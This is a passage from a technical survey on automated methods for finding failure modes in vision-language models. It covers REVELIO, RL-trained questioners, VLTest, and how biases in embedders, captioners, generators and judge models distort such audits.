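A wrong answer is easier to define in driving or robotics. *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2026) describes REVELIO, which searches for combinations of conditions under which a model repeatedly chooses the wrong action. The user supplies a list of concepts. The driving list has 30, including a cyclist, a chain barrier, fog, and modifiers such as "near" and "far". The indoor list has 33, including a tipped glass, a knife in a block and a toddler.

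REVELIO makes its own images of each combination. For driving, a program places the listed objects in CARLA, a driving simulator, and varies the rest of the scene at random. For indoor scenes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generates an image of a kitchen from the concepts' descriptions. In every driving scene, the model must choose between an emergency stop, slowing down and continuing. Indoors, the question depends on the hazard, such as whether broken glass on the floor could cut a child.

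If the model answers m images of a combination C, the estimated failure rate is

f(C) = (number of wrong answers) / m

Chaudhary and colleagues set m to 5 and call C a failure mode if f(C) is at least 60%, which means at least three wrong answers out of five. The threshold does not depend on the model's usual error rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong 45% of the time on random driving combinations, so a combination can count as a failure mode while being only slightly harder than average for that model.

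Thirty concepts allow about a billion combinations, many of them impossible, and the budget of 1,000 answers covers only 200. REVELIO offers two ways to choose them. The first is beam search, which tests single concepts, keeps the five best, adds one more concept to each and repeats, up to five concepts. It ranks candidates by

V(C) = f(C) − λ · max J(C, C′)

where C′ runs over the combinations already kept in that round, and J is the number of concepts two combinations share divided by the number in either. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the search has just kept "cyclist, distant container, fog". The combination "cyclist, distant container, rain" shares two of four concepts with it, so J is 0.5. With a failure rate of 80%, it scores 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. A combination with no shared concepts and a failure rate of 60% scores 0.6 and ranks higher.

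Beam search can miss failures that occur only when two concepts are combined. The second method therefore uses beam search for half of its tests and fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts failure rates for untested combinations and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The method then uses Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws one plausible set of failure rates from the model, tests a combination with a high rate in that draw, and refits the model. As a result, some tests go to combinations whose predicted failure rates are uncertain.

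The Gaussian process has a limitation that the paper does not acknowledge. It measures the similarity of two combinations by the number of concepts they share, and a Gaussian process with this measure can only predict a sum of separate effects:

predicted rate(C) = Σ w(c) over c in C

where w(c) is the contribution of concept c. It cannot represent two concepts that cause trouble only together, although the team chose the method partly to capture such effects. A more flexible version found about half as many driving failure modes (5.5% of tested combinations compared with 10.5%) and the same share indoors. With so few observations, the simpler model probably wastes fewer tests.

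### What REVELIO found

Chaudhary and colleagues audited five models. For each model, they took the ten combinations with the highest estimated failure rates and tested each combination on 20 new images. The table compares the second method's results with the error rate on random combinations.

| Audited model | Driving, random | Driving, ten worst | Indoor, random | Indoor, ten worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
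| Gemini 3 Flash, medium thinking | 9.5% | 96.0% | 1.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.3% | 98.0% | 0.7% | 74.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.1% | 100.0% | 2.2% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.5% | 100.0% | 0.9% | 42.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 37.1% | 100.0% | 0.9% | 42.5% |

The driving failures held up on new images, so they are real disagreements with the expected answers. Some involved missed hazards. Qwen3-VL mistook a dumpster in the lane for one on the sidewalk, noted the green light and drove on. Gemini 3 Flash slowed down for a cyclist when it should have stopped, and the simulated car hit the cyclist. Other failures were overcautious, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an emergency stop for a distant barrier in fog. Raising Gemini 3 Flash's thinking level from lowest to highest cut the share of tested driving combinations that were failure modes from 18.5% to 9.0%.

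The number of failure modes overstates how many different problems there are. One of the worst combinations for Gemini 3 Flash was a distant traffic cone on a wet road. The combination also specified that the cone was in the lane, which is its default position. Adding a particular town made a second failure mode, and adding a green light made a third. PRIME avoids this overcounting by requiring each tag to make the group harder.

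To test whether models failed to recognise what was in a scene or recognised it and still chose the wrong action, Chaudhary and colleagues asked them whether each concept was present. Gemini 3 Flash recognised a large container blocking the lane 98% of the time, yet chose the wrong action in 27% of the tests that included one. It recognised that the car was approaching an intersection only 21% of the time. These recognition rates could be too high, because the check added true-or-false statements about the scene to the driving question, which may have drawn the model's attention to the objects.

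Town02, one of the two simulator maps on REVELIO's list, was the concept most consistently linked to failure across models. This may be due more to the simulator than to the roads it depicts, and an engineer can learn very little from the name "Town02" about which streets to photograph. The failures have not been tested on real streets.

### When the rules or the pictures are wrong

REVELIO uses fixed rules to decide the right answer from the concepts in a combination. For example, an obstacle in the lane outranks a green light. This removes the need for a judge model, but a bad rule gives the same wrong answer for every image of a combination. The tested model then appears to fail consistently, so the search moves towards that combination. Testing new images of it does not expose the mistake.

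The team checked the driving rules in simulation. Cars that continued or only slowed when the rule called for a stop hit the obstacle, which supports those labels. The check does not cover emergency stops made when the rule called for slowing down, as in the foggy barrier example. Whether such a stop counts as a failure depends on how much unnecessary braking matters.

The indoor labels are less reliable. Two of the paper's authors reviewed 200 images, knowing the expected answer and the model's response. The model was wrong on 21. They attributed four errors to bad pictures, such as a tipped glass with no visible spill, and seven to doubtful labels, all for images of a covered electrical outlet near a toddler. Under the labeling rule, a covered outlet poses no shock risk, but the cover was often hard to see. Only ten of the 21 errors were clearly the model's. The five worst combinations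 that beam search found for Gemini 3 Flash at its highest thinking level all involve the same doubtful case, with a covered outlet and a standing toddler.

Five images are also too few to measure a failure rate well. A combination with a true failure rate of 30% has a 16% chance of producing at least three errors in five images, and about a 5% chance of producing at least six in ten. When the team doubled the number of images per combination (m) to 10 with the same budget, the share of indoor combinations that beam search identified as failure modes fell from 24.7% to zero. But the search also tested half as many combinations, so noise may not explain the whole drop.

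The indoor results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are too inconsistent to be explained by noise. In the beam search, 8.4% of combinations counted as failure modes, but the ten worst failed only 2.2% of the time on new images. At that rate, a combination would produce three errors in five images about once in 10,000 tries. The second method's ten worst combinations failed 74.5% of the time, even though the two methods share four of their five worst listed combinations. The images or questions may have differed between runs, and the indoor failure rates are unreliable until someone repeats the tests. The driving results are much more consistent.

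Many of the driving failures also affected other models. The ten worst driving combinations for Gemini 3 Flash made each of the other four models fail at least 76% of the time.

### Training a model to ask hard questions

REVELIO can only test what is on its list. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to write its own questions about photographs. This is a different team from the one behind the SVM method. The training uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries different outputs and those with higher rewards become more likely.

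The system has three models. The questioner, a small Qwen2.5-VL model, looks at a photograph and writes questions about it. The answerer is the audited model, which stays fixed. The verifier, Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking, decides whether each question is valid and whether the answer is correct. The questioner's reward for a question is

R = λ₁ · (δ_sem + δ_lex) · V · (1 − K) − λ₂ · (1 − V)

V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 otherwise. K is 1 if the verifier marks the answer correct and 0 if wrong. The questioner earns a positive reward only for a valid question that the answerer gets wrong, and receives a penalty for an invalid one. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the sizes of the two parts.

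The remaining terms reward variety. δ_sem is 1 minus the similarity between the question and the closest earlier question that the answerer got wrong about the same photograph. δ_lex is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of times the questioner has already used the same opening words across the dataset. Suppose the closest earlier question has a similarity of 0.6 and the opening "How many" has appeared three times. With both constants set to 1, the reward for a valid question with a wrong answer is 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. After 99 uses of "How many", it would be 0.41.

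Without these terms, the questioner kept repeating a narrow set of questions that worked. The answerer then got 66.7% of valid questions wrong, compared with 47.6% under the full reward, but the questions covered only 108 skills instead of 126. Without the penalty for invalid questions, the share of valid questions fell from 83% to 76%.

A valid question must be grammatical, require looking at the picture, have one clear answer and ask for only one thing. Some of the results seem to break the last rule. The paper's example of a successful question asks for a traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of the stop sign above it, which takes several steps to answer. A person might also reasonably object to a compass direction in a photograph.

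### What the questioner found

Jain and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from COCO to test three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small next to the leading chat models. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL as both questioner and answerer, training raised the failure rate on valid questions from 32.2% to 47.6%. The best competing method, which writes follow-up questions based on the model's first answers, reached 39.9%.

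Earlier studies had identified weaknesses by hand, including orientation, viewpoint and depth. For comparison, Jain and colleagues used language models to name and group the skills needed to answer the questions, and sorted the questions by skill. Eleven skills appeared only in the trained questioners' questions, including judging whether parts are connected, spotting damage and comparing parts of an object. The answerer failed on roughly half of the questions in these groups.

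This is weaker evidence of new failures than it sounds. The team compared the method with other automatic questioners, one of which they had trained on questions from seven earlier benchmarks, not with the full list of weaknesses that people had found. The skill counts also leave out any skill with 20 or fewer questions, so a skill can look exclusive to one method even if another method produced 20 questions on it. The paper lists recognising user interfaces as a skill that both trained questioners missed, but elsewhere gives a 56.6% failure rate on it for the same pair of models. The paper concludes that the method found "16% more failures", but this figure also counts skills, 126 compared with 109.

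The more useful result may be that some failures persist in larger models while others become much rarer. With the smaller questioner, all three audited models got between 49% and 58% of questions about signs wrong. The smallest model got 58% of questions about fine differences wrong, but the largest got only 12% wrong.

### When the verifier is wrong

This training uses no labels or human judges to determine the right answer, so the verifier's mistakes affect what the questioner learns. If the verifier wrongly rejects a correct answer, the questioner earns a reward and will ask more questions like it. If the answerer and the verifier misread a sign in the same way, the answer counts as correct and the questioner learns to ask other kinds of questions. The second error is harder to notice because the failure never appears in the results. The answerer and the verifier are both Qwen models,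 which could make shared mistakes more common.

Jain and colleagues used a different judge, Gemini 3 Flash, for the published scores, so a question that fools only the Qwen verifier can earn a reward in training without raising the final failure rate. They also collected five human judgements per example. Gemini's judgements matched the human ones on whether a question was valid in 80% of 2,000 cases, and on whether the answer was wrong in 75% of 1,200 cases.

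A 25% disagreement rate is large compared with the gap between methods. Suppose the judge mislabels a quarter of right answers and a quarter of wrong ones. If t is the true failure rate, the measured rate is

0.75t + 0.25(1 − t) = 0.25 + 0.5t

The measured 47.6% would then correspond to a true rate of about 45%, and the competing method's 39.9% to about 30%. Evenly spread mistakes would make the advantage look smaller than it is. But the trained questioner writes longer, more detailed questions, and if the judge makes more mistakes on those, part of the measured advantage could come from those mistakes. The team reports that its human study confirmed the gains, which makes this less likely.

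### Controls for images and questions changed together

*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, October 2026) does more to check each reported failure. It starts from a picture and question that the model answers correctly, then changes the picture, the wording or both. It audits eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

As with LANCE's edits, a change can alter the right answer, so a vision-language model acts as judge in two steps. It first decides whether the original answer still holds, without seeing the audited model's response, and then whether that response is wrong. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the suspected failures. Between 88.8% and 94.6% of the reported failures were also failures according to human labels. These figures do not cover missed failures. For example, the method does not count an error when a change alters the right answer and the audited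 model repeats the old one.

To blame a combination of changes, Duan and colleagues also require the model to answer correctly when only the picture or only the wording has changed. The two changes may still simply add up. The team tests this with the model's margin η, the log-probability of the best correct answer minus that of the wrong answer it gave. If the effects add, the margin with both changes should be

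η(both) = η(picture) + η(wording) − η(neither)

Suppose the margin is 2.0 with no changes, 1.2 with the new picture and 0.9 with the new wording. The formula predicts a margin of 0.1 with both changes, so the model should still answer correctly. If it fails anyway, the changes interact. Only 16.5% of the joint failures with available scores were of this kind, so most came from two smaller effects adding up. VLTest reports individual failures without describing what they have in common, so someone would still have to group and name them to identify failure modes.

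### Fixed lists, free questions and user queries

A fixed list of concepts lets researchers measure a failure rate for a given kind of scene, such as distant barriers in fog, because they can render more examples of it. But REVELIO could not have found the trouble with signs, because the only road signals on its list are red and green lights. A much longer list helps. *Visual Concept Ranking* (2026) tests tens of thousands of visual concepts for their effect on a model's output. As with PRIME's tag combinations, some findings will be due to chance. At the usual 5% significance level, testing 20,000 concepts with no effect would produce about 1,000 false findings.

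A user's query can expose associations that have no right answer, such as who looks like a CEO. Neither REVELIO nor the trained questioner is built to score these. The result of such a query depends on the two captions and on what the user notices in the clusters.

Free questions can reveal more kinds of failure, though they are limited by the photographs and by the questions the questioner can generate. Their failure rates are harder to interpret because the questions are chosen to be difficult. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the failure rate on recognising user interfaces was 23.5% with the smaller questioner and 50.0% with the larger one. Neither figure can be used to predict how often the model would misread a screen for an ordinary user.

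## Whether the auditing model passes on its own shortcuts

A bias in an auditing model can make a search miss a real failure, report one that does not exist, or describe a real one wrongly. Eyuboglu and colleagues warned in their Domino paper that biased embeddings could hide failures on some groups of images. Since then, researchers have measured biases in every kind of auditing model, though mostly outside audits.

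### Shortcuts in the embedder

CLIP relies on context too. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal to measure this. They collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, then removed unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they kept the photographs with the two backgrounds on which one CLIP model did best and worst, if the accuracies differed by more than 5 points. The final set has 45 animals and about 13,000 photographs. The table shows that model's results when choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet class names.

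| Animal | Easier background | Accuracy | Harder background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | snow | 98% | grass | 71% |
| Black swan | water | 94% | earth | 69% |
| Flamingo | water | 80% | sky | 55% |
| Vulture | sky | 88% | tree | 42% |
| Dung beetle | earth | 57% | hand | 17% |

All 21 CLIP models the team tested did worse on the harder backgrounds, by 9 to 30 points. Larger models and models trained on carefully filtered data dropped less, but more training data alone did not reliably help. The team had used the model with the 30-point drop to choose the backgrounds, so that drop is probably inflated. Three other CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data dropped by 22 to 24 points.

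A drop like this can hide a failure when a search uses CLIP to check that pictures show the right object. Suppose the audited model misclassifies 40 of 100 photographs of vultures in trees. CLIP recognises the vulture in 42 of the 100, so the search discards the other 58. If 30 of the 40 errors are among those 58, the search finds 10 errors in 42 photographs, an error rate of 24% instead of the true 40%.

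Researchers disagree about what causes these gaps. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that background cues alone cannot explain them. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which covers 18 versions of CLIP, shows that accuracy is an imperfect guide to the cause. CLIP can correctly identify a water ouzel (a bird that lives by streams) from the surrounding water, and it can mistake a jaguar for a cheetah even when its answer depends on the animal. The cause matters less for an audit than for repairing CLIP, because the search misses the vultures in trees whether CLIP fails on the tree or on the shape of a perched bird.

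CLIP's sensitivity to backgrounds can also help a search for failures. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly over water but only 70.1% over land. Waterbirds is also a standard dataset for scoring slice discovery methods. Embeddings that strongly reflect the background make it easy to group waterbirds over land, so CLIP's own shortcut may help these methods find the one planted in the dataset. A good score on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that the same method would find a shortcut that CLIP's embeddings barely reflect.

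### Differences that embeddings barely record

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) finds such gaps automatically by comparing CLIP with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without text. A pair of photographs is "CLIP-blind" if its cosine similarity is above 0.95 in CLIP's space but below 0.6 in DINOv2's. The team looked for differences within such pairs and turned them into 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Chat models got credit for a pair only if they answered both of its questions correctly, and most scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

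GPT-4 sorted the differences into nine patterns, including orientation, counting, viewpoint, and the relative position of objects. The team then tested ten CLIP-style models, the largest with about 5 billion parameters, on 15 pairs for each pattern. The original OpenAI model matched 19% of the pairs correctly, and the best newer model matched 39%. Larger models did clearly better on only two patterns, colour and the state of an object. No model got more than 27% of the orientation pairs right.

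Suppose a classifier gets 40 of 100 dogs facing left wrong and 5 of 100 dogs facing right, and the embeddings of the two sets are nearly the same. Clustering on the embeddings alone would put all 200 photographs in one group with an error rate of 22.5%. Domino also uses the classifier's predictions, so it could separate most of the 45 errors from the correct answers. But it could not name the group of errors, because "a dog facing left" and "a dog facing right" would match it about equally well. A person looking at the errors would have a good chance of noticing that 40 of the 45 dogs face left.

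CLIP's text embeddings have similar gaps. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces MultiMon, which searches a collection of sentences for pairs that CLIP embeds almost identically but whose meanings differ according to a separate text model. A language model reads 150 of these pairs, describes the general patterns and writes new pairs to test each pattern. MultiMon found 14 patterns. For example, CLIP's text embeddings barely distinguish a sentence from its negation, or "a few" from "many".

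The weakness with negation matters because some failures involve something missing, such as the chest drain in the X-rays of untreated patients. With an embedder that has this weakness, a search for "a chest X-ray without a drain" may return X-rays that show one. It is safer to rank the images by similarity to "a chest X-ray with a drain" and examine the bottom of the list. LADDER does something similar when it compares images that match an attribute with images that do not.

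The same embeddings can also affect generated test images, because many image generators use CLIP to encode the prompt. Tong and colleagues checked images from five generators by hand and found errors on 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20.5% for a baseline. Those generators date from 2023 or earlier, and later ones follow prompts more closely, so the rate is probably lower now.

According to *From What to How* (2025), CLIP resists spurious correlations better than linear classifiers but handles ambiguous class names and text in images much worse. "Crane", for instance, can mean a bird or a machine. If a search for unusual photographs of cranes returns construction sites, a bird classifier will appear to fail on all of them.

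### Military vehicles and scarce training data

An embedder may also do badly on a whole subject because its training data contained little of it. Alblas and colleagues tested this by running the same method on dogs, which are common on the web, and on military vehicles, which are much rarer. The method found fairly sensible groups of dogs.

The team first checked that the method could detect known problems. They damaged every dog photograph with artificial rain, snow, motion blur or one of two kinds of blackout, which cut classification accuracy from 90% to 38%. The method sorted the damaged photographs into three groups, one for rain and snow, one mostly for bars across the image, and one for blur and partial blackout. The severity of the damage did not affect the grouping. The chat model's descriptions mostly fitted the groups, but it also called the third group "indoor", which was wrong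 for its pictures.

Results on the vehicles were less useful. The team combined 2,197 images from three military collections and got 22 clusters, most of which came from a single collection. The descriptions repeated phrases such as "low resolution" and "small", so they hardly distinguished one cluster from another. The clusters in the video frames from Ukraine were compact and well separated, but they mainly grouped frames by source video, which the team could have read from the file records.

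Alblas and colleagues used the silhouette score to check whether subtracting the class average had removed the main object as intended. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when images lie closer to others of their own true class than to images of other classes.

| Images | Score before subtraction | Score after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 0.64 | −0.13 |
| All military vehicles | 0.75 | 0.22 |

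The subtraction removed the breed from the dog embeddings but only part of the vehicle type from the vehicle embeddings. It changed the score very little on the Ukrainian frames alone, because their embeddings were not grouped by vehicle type before the subtraction.

Alblas and colleagues say their results cannot distinguish between two plausible explanations. The embedder may represent military vehicles badly because it saw few of them in training. Or the surroundings may vary so little that the average embedding of a vehicle type includes the snow or forest where it was always filmed. Running the method on dogs filmed in only three videos could help tell these explanations apart. If the dogs also clustered by video, unvaried surroundings would be enough to explain the result.

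This study also includes a direct test of an auditing model that shares the audited model's weaknesses, because the same CLIP model was used for both roles on the Ukrainian frames. It classified the vehicles by comparing them with class names, and its embeddings were used to form the clusters. The search still isolated the cluster in which accuracy was 44%. The model could not name those vehicles reliably, but its embeddings still reflected the poor quality of the footage. Using one model for both roles therefore does not hide every failure, although this is only one small example.

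### Captioners that add objects

A captioner can describe things that are not in the picture. Random mistakes mostly add noise to a search. Mistakes that occur with a particular feature are more harmful, because they can look like a pattern in the audited model's errors.

*Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) is a method for detecting these mistakes from a collection of images with machine-written captions, without access to the captioner. It returns a false statement and the visual feature that goes with it. For example, a system that writes X-ray reports might wrongly mention an enlarged heart whenever the patient has a pacemaker.

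In the first stage, Symbal looks for the false statement. It splits the captions into sentences and clusters them by meaning. A vision-language model checks each sentence against its picture, and each cluster's score is the average of these checks. A language model then summarises the cluster that fits its pictures worst, for example as "handbag".

In the second stage, Symbal looks for the visual feature. It takes only the pictures whose captions contain a sentence from that cluster, groups them by their image embeddings, and scores each group in the same way. It then recaptions the pictures in the group with the most false statements and has a language model summarise what they share, which might be "bus".

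To test Symbal, the team inserted false statements into the captions of existing photographs and X-rays, so that each statement tended to appear with a chosen object. This gave 420 datasets with known answers. In 63.8% of these datasets, Symbal named both the statement and the object within its first five guesses. The best alternative, which gave a sample of the captions to a large language model, did so in 17.1%.

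The overall rate mostly reflects everyday photographs. The published percentages are consistent with 360 photograph datasets and 60 X-ray datasets. In the second stage, Symbal's first five guesses included the right feature for 69.7% of the photograph datasets but only 36.7% of the X-ray datasets. Its first guess was right for 49.7% and 11.7%, respectively.

The choice of auditing model changed these results a lot. With one text embedder, Symbal found the false statement in 93.9% of the photograph datasets when the scoring model was given the pictures, but in only 67.2% when it was given a new caption of each picture. Those captions come from another captioner, which can leave out or invent details.

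Varma and colleagues then looked for real errors. In captions by LLaVA 1.5, an open chat model that accepts images, false mentions of a handbag were 3.1 times as common when the picture showed a bus. In ShareGPT4V, a set of machine-written captions that developers use to train other models, false mentions of a white tablecloth were 17.2 times as common when there was a table. The handbag result is more informative, because a captioner has little reason to mention a tablecloth when there is no table. The larger ratio may mostly show that captions about tables sometimes get the cloth wrong.

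These ratios also depend on the auditing models. An object detector decided which pictures contained a bus, and the vision-language model that scored sentences in the search also decided which handbags were false. If that model tends to overlook real handbags near buses, its errors would both produce the pattern and appear to confirm it. The team reports that its automatic labels agreed closely with human judgements, which makes this less likely.

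Suppose, as an invented example, that a captioner wrongly mentions a handbag in 3.1% of pictures with a bus and 1% of pictures without one. If buses appear in 60% of the audited model's errors and 10% of its correct answers, false handbags will appear in 2.3% of the captions for errors and 1.2% of the captions for correct answers. Handbags then look like a feature of the errors, although the buses explain the whole difference.

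Bias-to-Text has some protection against this because it uses CLIP to check each keyword against the pictures. The DeepMind pipeline has more protection because it generates new pictures with handbags and measures the failure rate on those. Neither step recovers a word that the captioner never wrote.

### Generators and editors that fall back on the familiar

A generator's biases mainly distort how often each kind of picture appears. For example, blue crayfish made up 9 of 100 generated pictures, but only about one in 10,000 real crayfish is blue. If a classifier failed on half of all blue crayfish and 1% of the others, its overall failure rate would be about 1.0% on real crayfish but 5.4% on the generated ones. The failure rate measured on blue crayfish alone would be 50% in both cases, provided the generator drew them realistically.

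Image generators also tend to fail at unusual requests. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, and it often drew the usual four. If an audit assumed the picture had five rings, a model that correctly reported four would be marked wrong. In this study, people reviewed every picture and rejected bad ones, so such cases did not enter the results.

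An image editor can introduce a stereotype along with the requested change. In LANCE, an edit from "woman" to "lifeguard" also changed the person's apparent gender. As with the miniskirt edit, either change could then explain a different answer from the audited model. If the audited model also associates lifeguards with men, its answer may not change, and the edit would not test how it handles a female lifeguard.

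### Judges that give the familiar answer

Vo and colleagues made their altered pictures to test vision-language models, which many audits use as judges. They added a leg to 91 animals and changed logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and other images. Five leading models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, identified the original versions and counted their parts with 100% accuracy. On the altered versions, their counting accuracy averaged 17.05%. In 75.7% of cases they gave the correct answer for the familiar version, such as four legs for a dog with five.

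A simple classifier trained on features from the models' image encoders counted legs with 95.26% accuracy, so the encoders captured the needed information and were probably not the main cause of the errors. The background seems to trigger the familiar answer, since removing it raised average accuracy to 38.14%. Asking the models to recheck their answers helped only marginally. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later in 2025, showed the same bias, though newer models may do better.

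A judge like this affects an audit of edited pictures in two ways. If the audited model says that a five-legged dog has four legs, the judge may accept the answer, and the audit misses the failure. If the judge first has to confirm that the edit worked, it may find only four legs and reject a good picture, which would leave the less unusual pictures in the audit. Cropping or masking the background before asking the judge might reduce both errors.

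The size of the effect depends on how often the judge makes the audited model's mistakes. Suppose the audited model errs on 100 of 1,000 pictures, or 10%. If the judge makes the same mistake on a tenth of those, it reports 90 errors, or 9%. If it shares 60% of them, it reports 40, or 4%. In general, the measured rate is

m = e(1 − s) + (1 − e)a

where e is the true error rate, s is the share of errors that the judge also makes, and a is the share of correct answers that it wrongly rejects. With e = 10%, s = 60% and a = 3%, the measured rate is 6.7%. This looks much closer to the truth than 4%, but 27 of the 67 reported errors would be correct answers.

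Shared mistakes are most harmful when they concentrate in one kind of picture. In the next example, the audited model fails on half of the pictures in a slice. The judge shares 90% of those errors but only 10% of the model's errors elsewhere.

| Pictures | Number | Real errors | Errors the judge reports | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the slice | 100 | 50 | 5 | 5% |
| All others | 900 | 50 | 45 | 5% |

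The true gap between the slice and the other pictures is 44 points, but the measured gap is zero. An engineer who saw these results would conclude that the model had no weakness on this slice.

### How far models' errors overlap

The best measurements of shared errors come from language models answering text questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency. It takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, c_obs, and compares it with the share expected if their errors were independent, c_exp:

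k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If two models are each right 90% of the time, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In the example above, suppose the judge also errs on 10% of pictures. If it shares 10% of the audited model's errors, both are wrong on 1% of pictures, as expected by chance, and k is 0. If it shares 60% of them, both are wrong on 6% of pictures and both are right on 86%, so c_obs is 0.92 and k is about 0.56.

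Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a measure called CAPA, which keeps the same outer formula but defines c_obs as the average over all questions of

Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o) over the answer options o

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. This is the chance that both models would pick the same answer. The value of c_exp also changes, to allow for two independent models choosing the same wrong option by luck.

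The team then had nine language models judge 39 others on 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the right answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. After correcting for the judged models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, marked the 7-billion version right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

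Across 130 language models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. It also shows how an image model can inherit errors from a text model. When a Llama model that accepts images and a related text-only model both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

Using several judges may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

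Choosing a judge from another company is sensible, but there is little evidence on how much it helps. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared a GPT model with several Claude models on 46 questions and found that they shared some of their high-confidence wrong answers. The study had only 12 such cases, and the result was not statistically significant.

These figures don't apply directly to pictures, but vision models also share weaknesses. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much 89 vision models depend on misleading cues in each class. The models tended to be most dependent in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. *Eyes Wide Shut?* found a correlation above 0.7 between CLIP's scores on the nine visual patterns and those of LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, two chat models that use CLIP to encode images. That figure is uncertain because it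 rests on only nine patterns, but it supports avoiding a judge that uses the same image encoder as the audited model.

### Checks that do not depend on the same models

An auditing model can have shortcuts and still be useful, as long as they differ from the audited model's, at least on the pictures that matter. CounterAnimal offers some evidence that this is possible. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP on the dataset's harder backgrounds, while CLIP did better on earlier tests built around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. Each test set used one kind of model's failures to select pictures, which exaggerates the contrast, but the results still suggest that the two kinds of model fail on different photographs. CLIP can therefore help expose a narrow classifier's dependence on a cue.

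*Eyes Wide Shut?* applies the same idea to CLIP itself. DINOv2 learned from images without captions, so it can distinguish pictures that CLIP treats as the same. Searching with both kinds of embedding could find failures that one alone would miss, although Domino did about equally well on trained photograph classifiers with CLIP and with a purely visual embedding.

Human checks can correct many of the remaining errors, but only if they include pictures the judge passed. Most audits ask people to confirm only the reported failures, which removes false alarms but leaves every missed failure in place. In the earlier example, the judge shares 60% of the audited model's errors and never rejects a correct answer, so it passes 960 pictures, of which 60 are errors. A person who checked a random 100 of the 960 would expect to find about six errors. Finding six would suggest that the judge had missed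 between about 20 and 120 in total, which is a wide range but enough to show that the measured 4% is too low.

Real photographs provide a similar check on generators, as they did for PromptAttack's orange minivans, but the search for them must not rely on the same biased embedder. CounterAnimal avoids this problem during collection because its photographs came from people who had recorded which animal they saw, and annotators labelled the backgrounds.

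It is unclear how much the list of failures for one audited model would change if auditing models with different biases searched for them. Tong and colleagues come close to testing this. They used three language models to describe the weaknesses of CLIP's text embeddings, and GPT-4 found 14, Claude 11 and GPT-3.5 eight. The results also depended on which sentences were searched. Only photograph captions revealed the weakness with past and present events, and only a collection of sentences for testing reasoning revealed the one with numbers. Without example sentences, the language models named just two of the 14 weaknesses.

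However, those three language models differed mainly in ability, and the audited model handled only text. The GH-ESD benchmark comes closer to ordinary vision audits, since it ran HiBug2 once with a GPT model and once with Gemini. The two versions scored about the same, but each could have found failing slices that the other missed.

A direct comparison would run several auditing models on one classifier, confirm every failure on real photographs, and count how many the models find in common. Suppose two auditing models each find 20 confirmed failures, and 15 appear on both lists. If their searches were independent, the total number of failures would be about 20 × 20 / 15, or 27, and the two lists together would contain 25 of them. If the models tend to miss the same failures, their lists will overlap more and this estimate will be too low.

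## Failures that words do not capture

Language-guided searches miss failures for four reasons: nobody proposes the right phrase, a method's fixed list lacks it, the models can't find or draw what it describes, or no short phrase describes the cause. Better proposals, longer lists and better models can help with the first three, but not the last. Using several auditing models can recover a failure that one of them missed, but only if at least one of them can describe it.

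### Why a search misses a failure

A failure can be easy to describe and still not occur to anyone. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) looked for photographs in which a vision-language model reports an object that is not there. PaliGemma, a small open model from Google, reported a leopard in photographs of beads. The mistake may come from the existence of leopard-patterned beads, although the beads in these photographs had other patterns. A person or language model listing things that might be mistaken for a leopard would probably start with other big cats and might never list beads.

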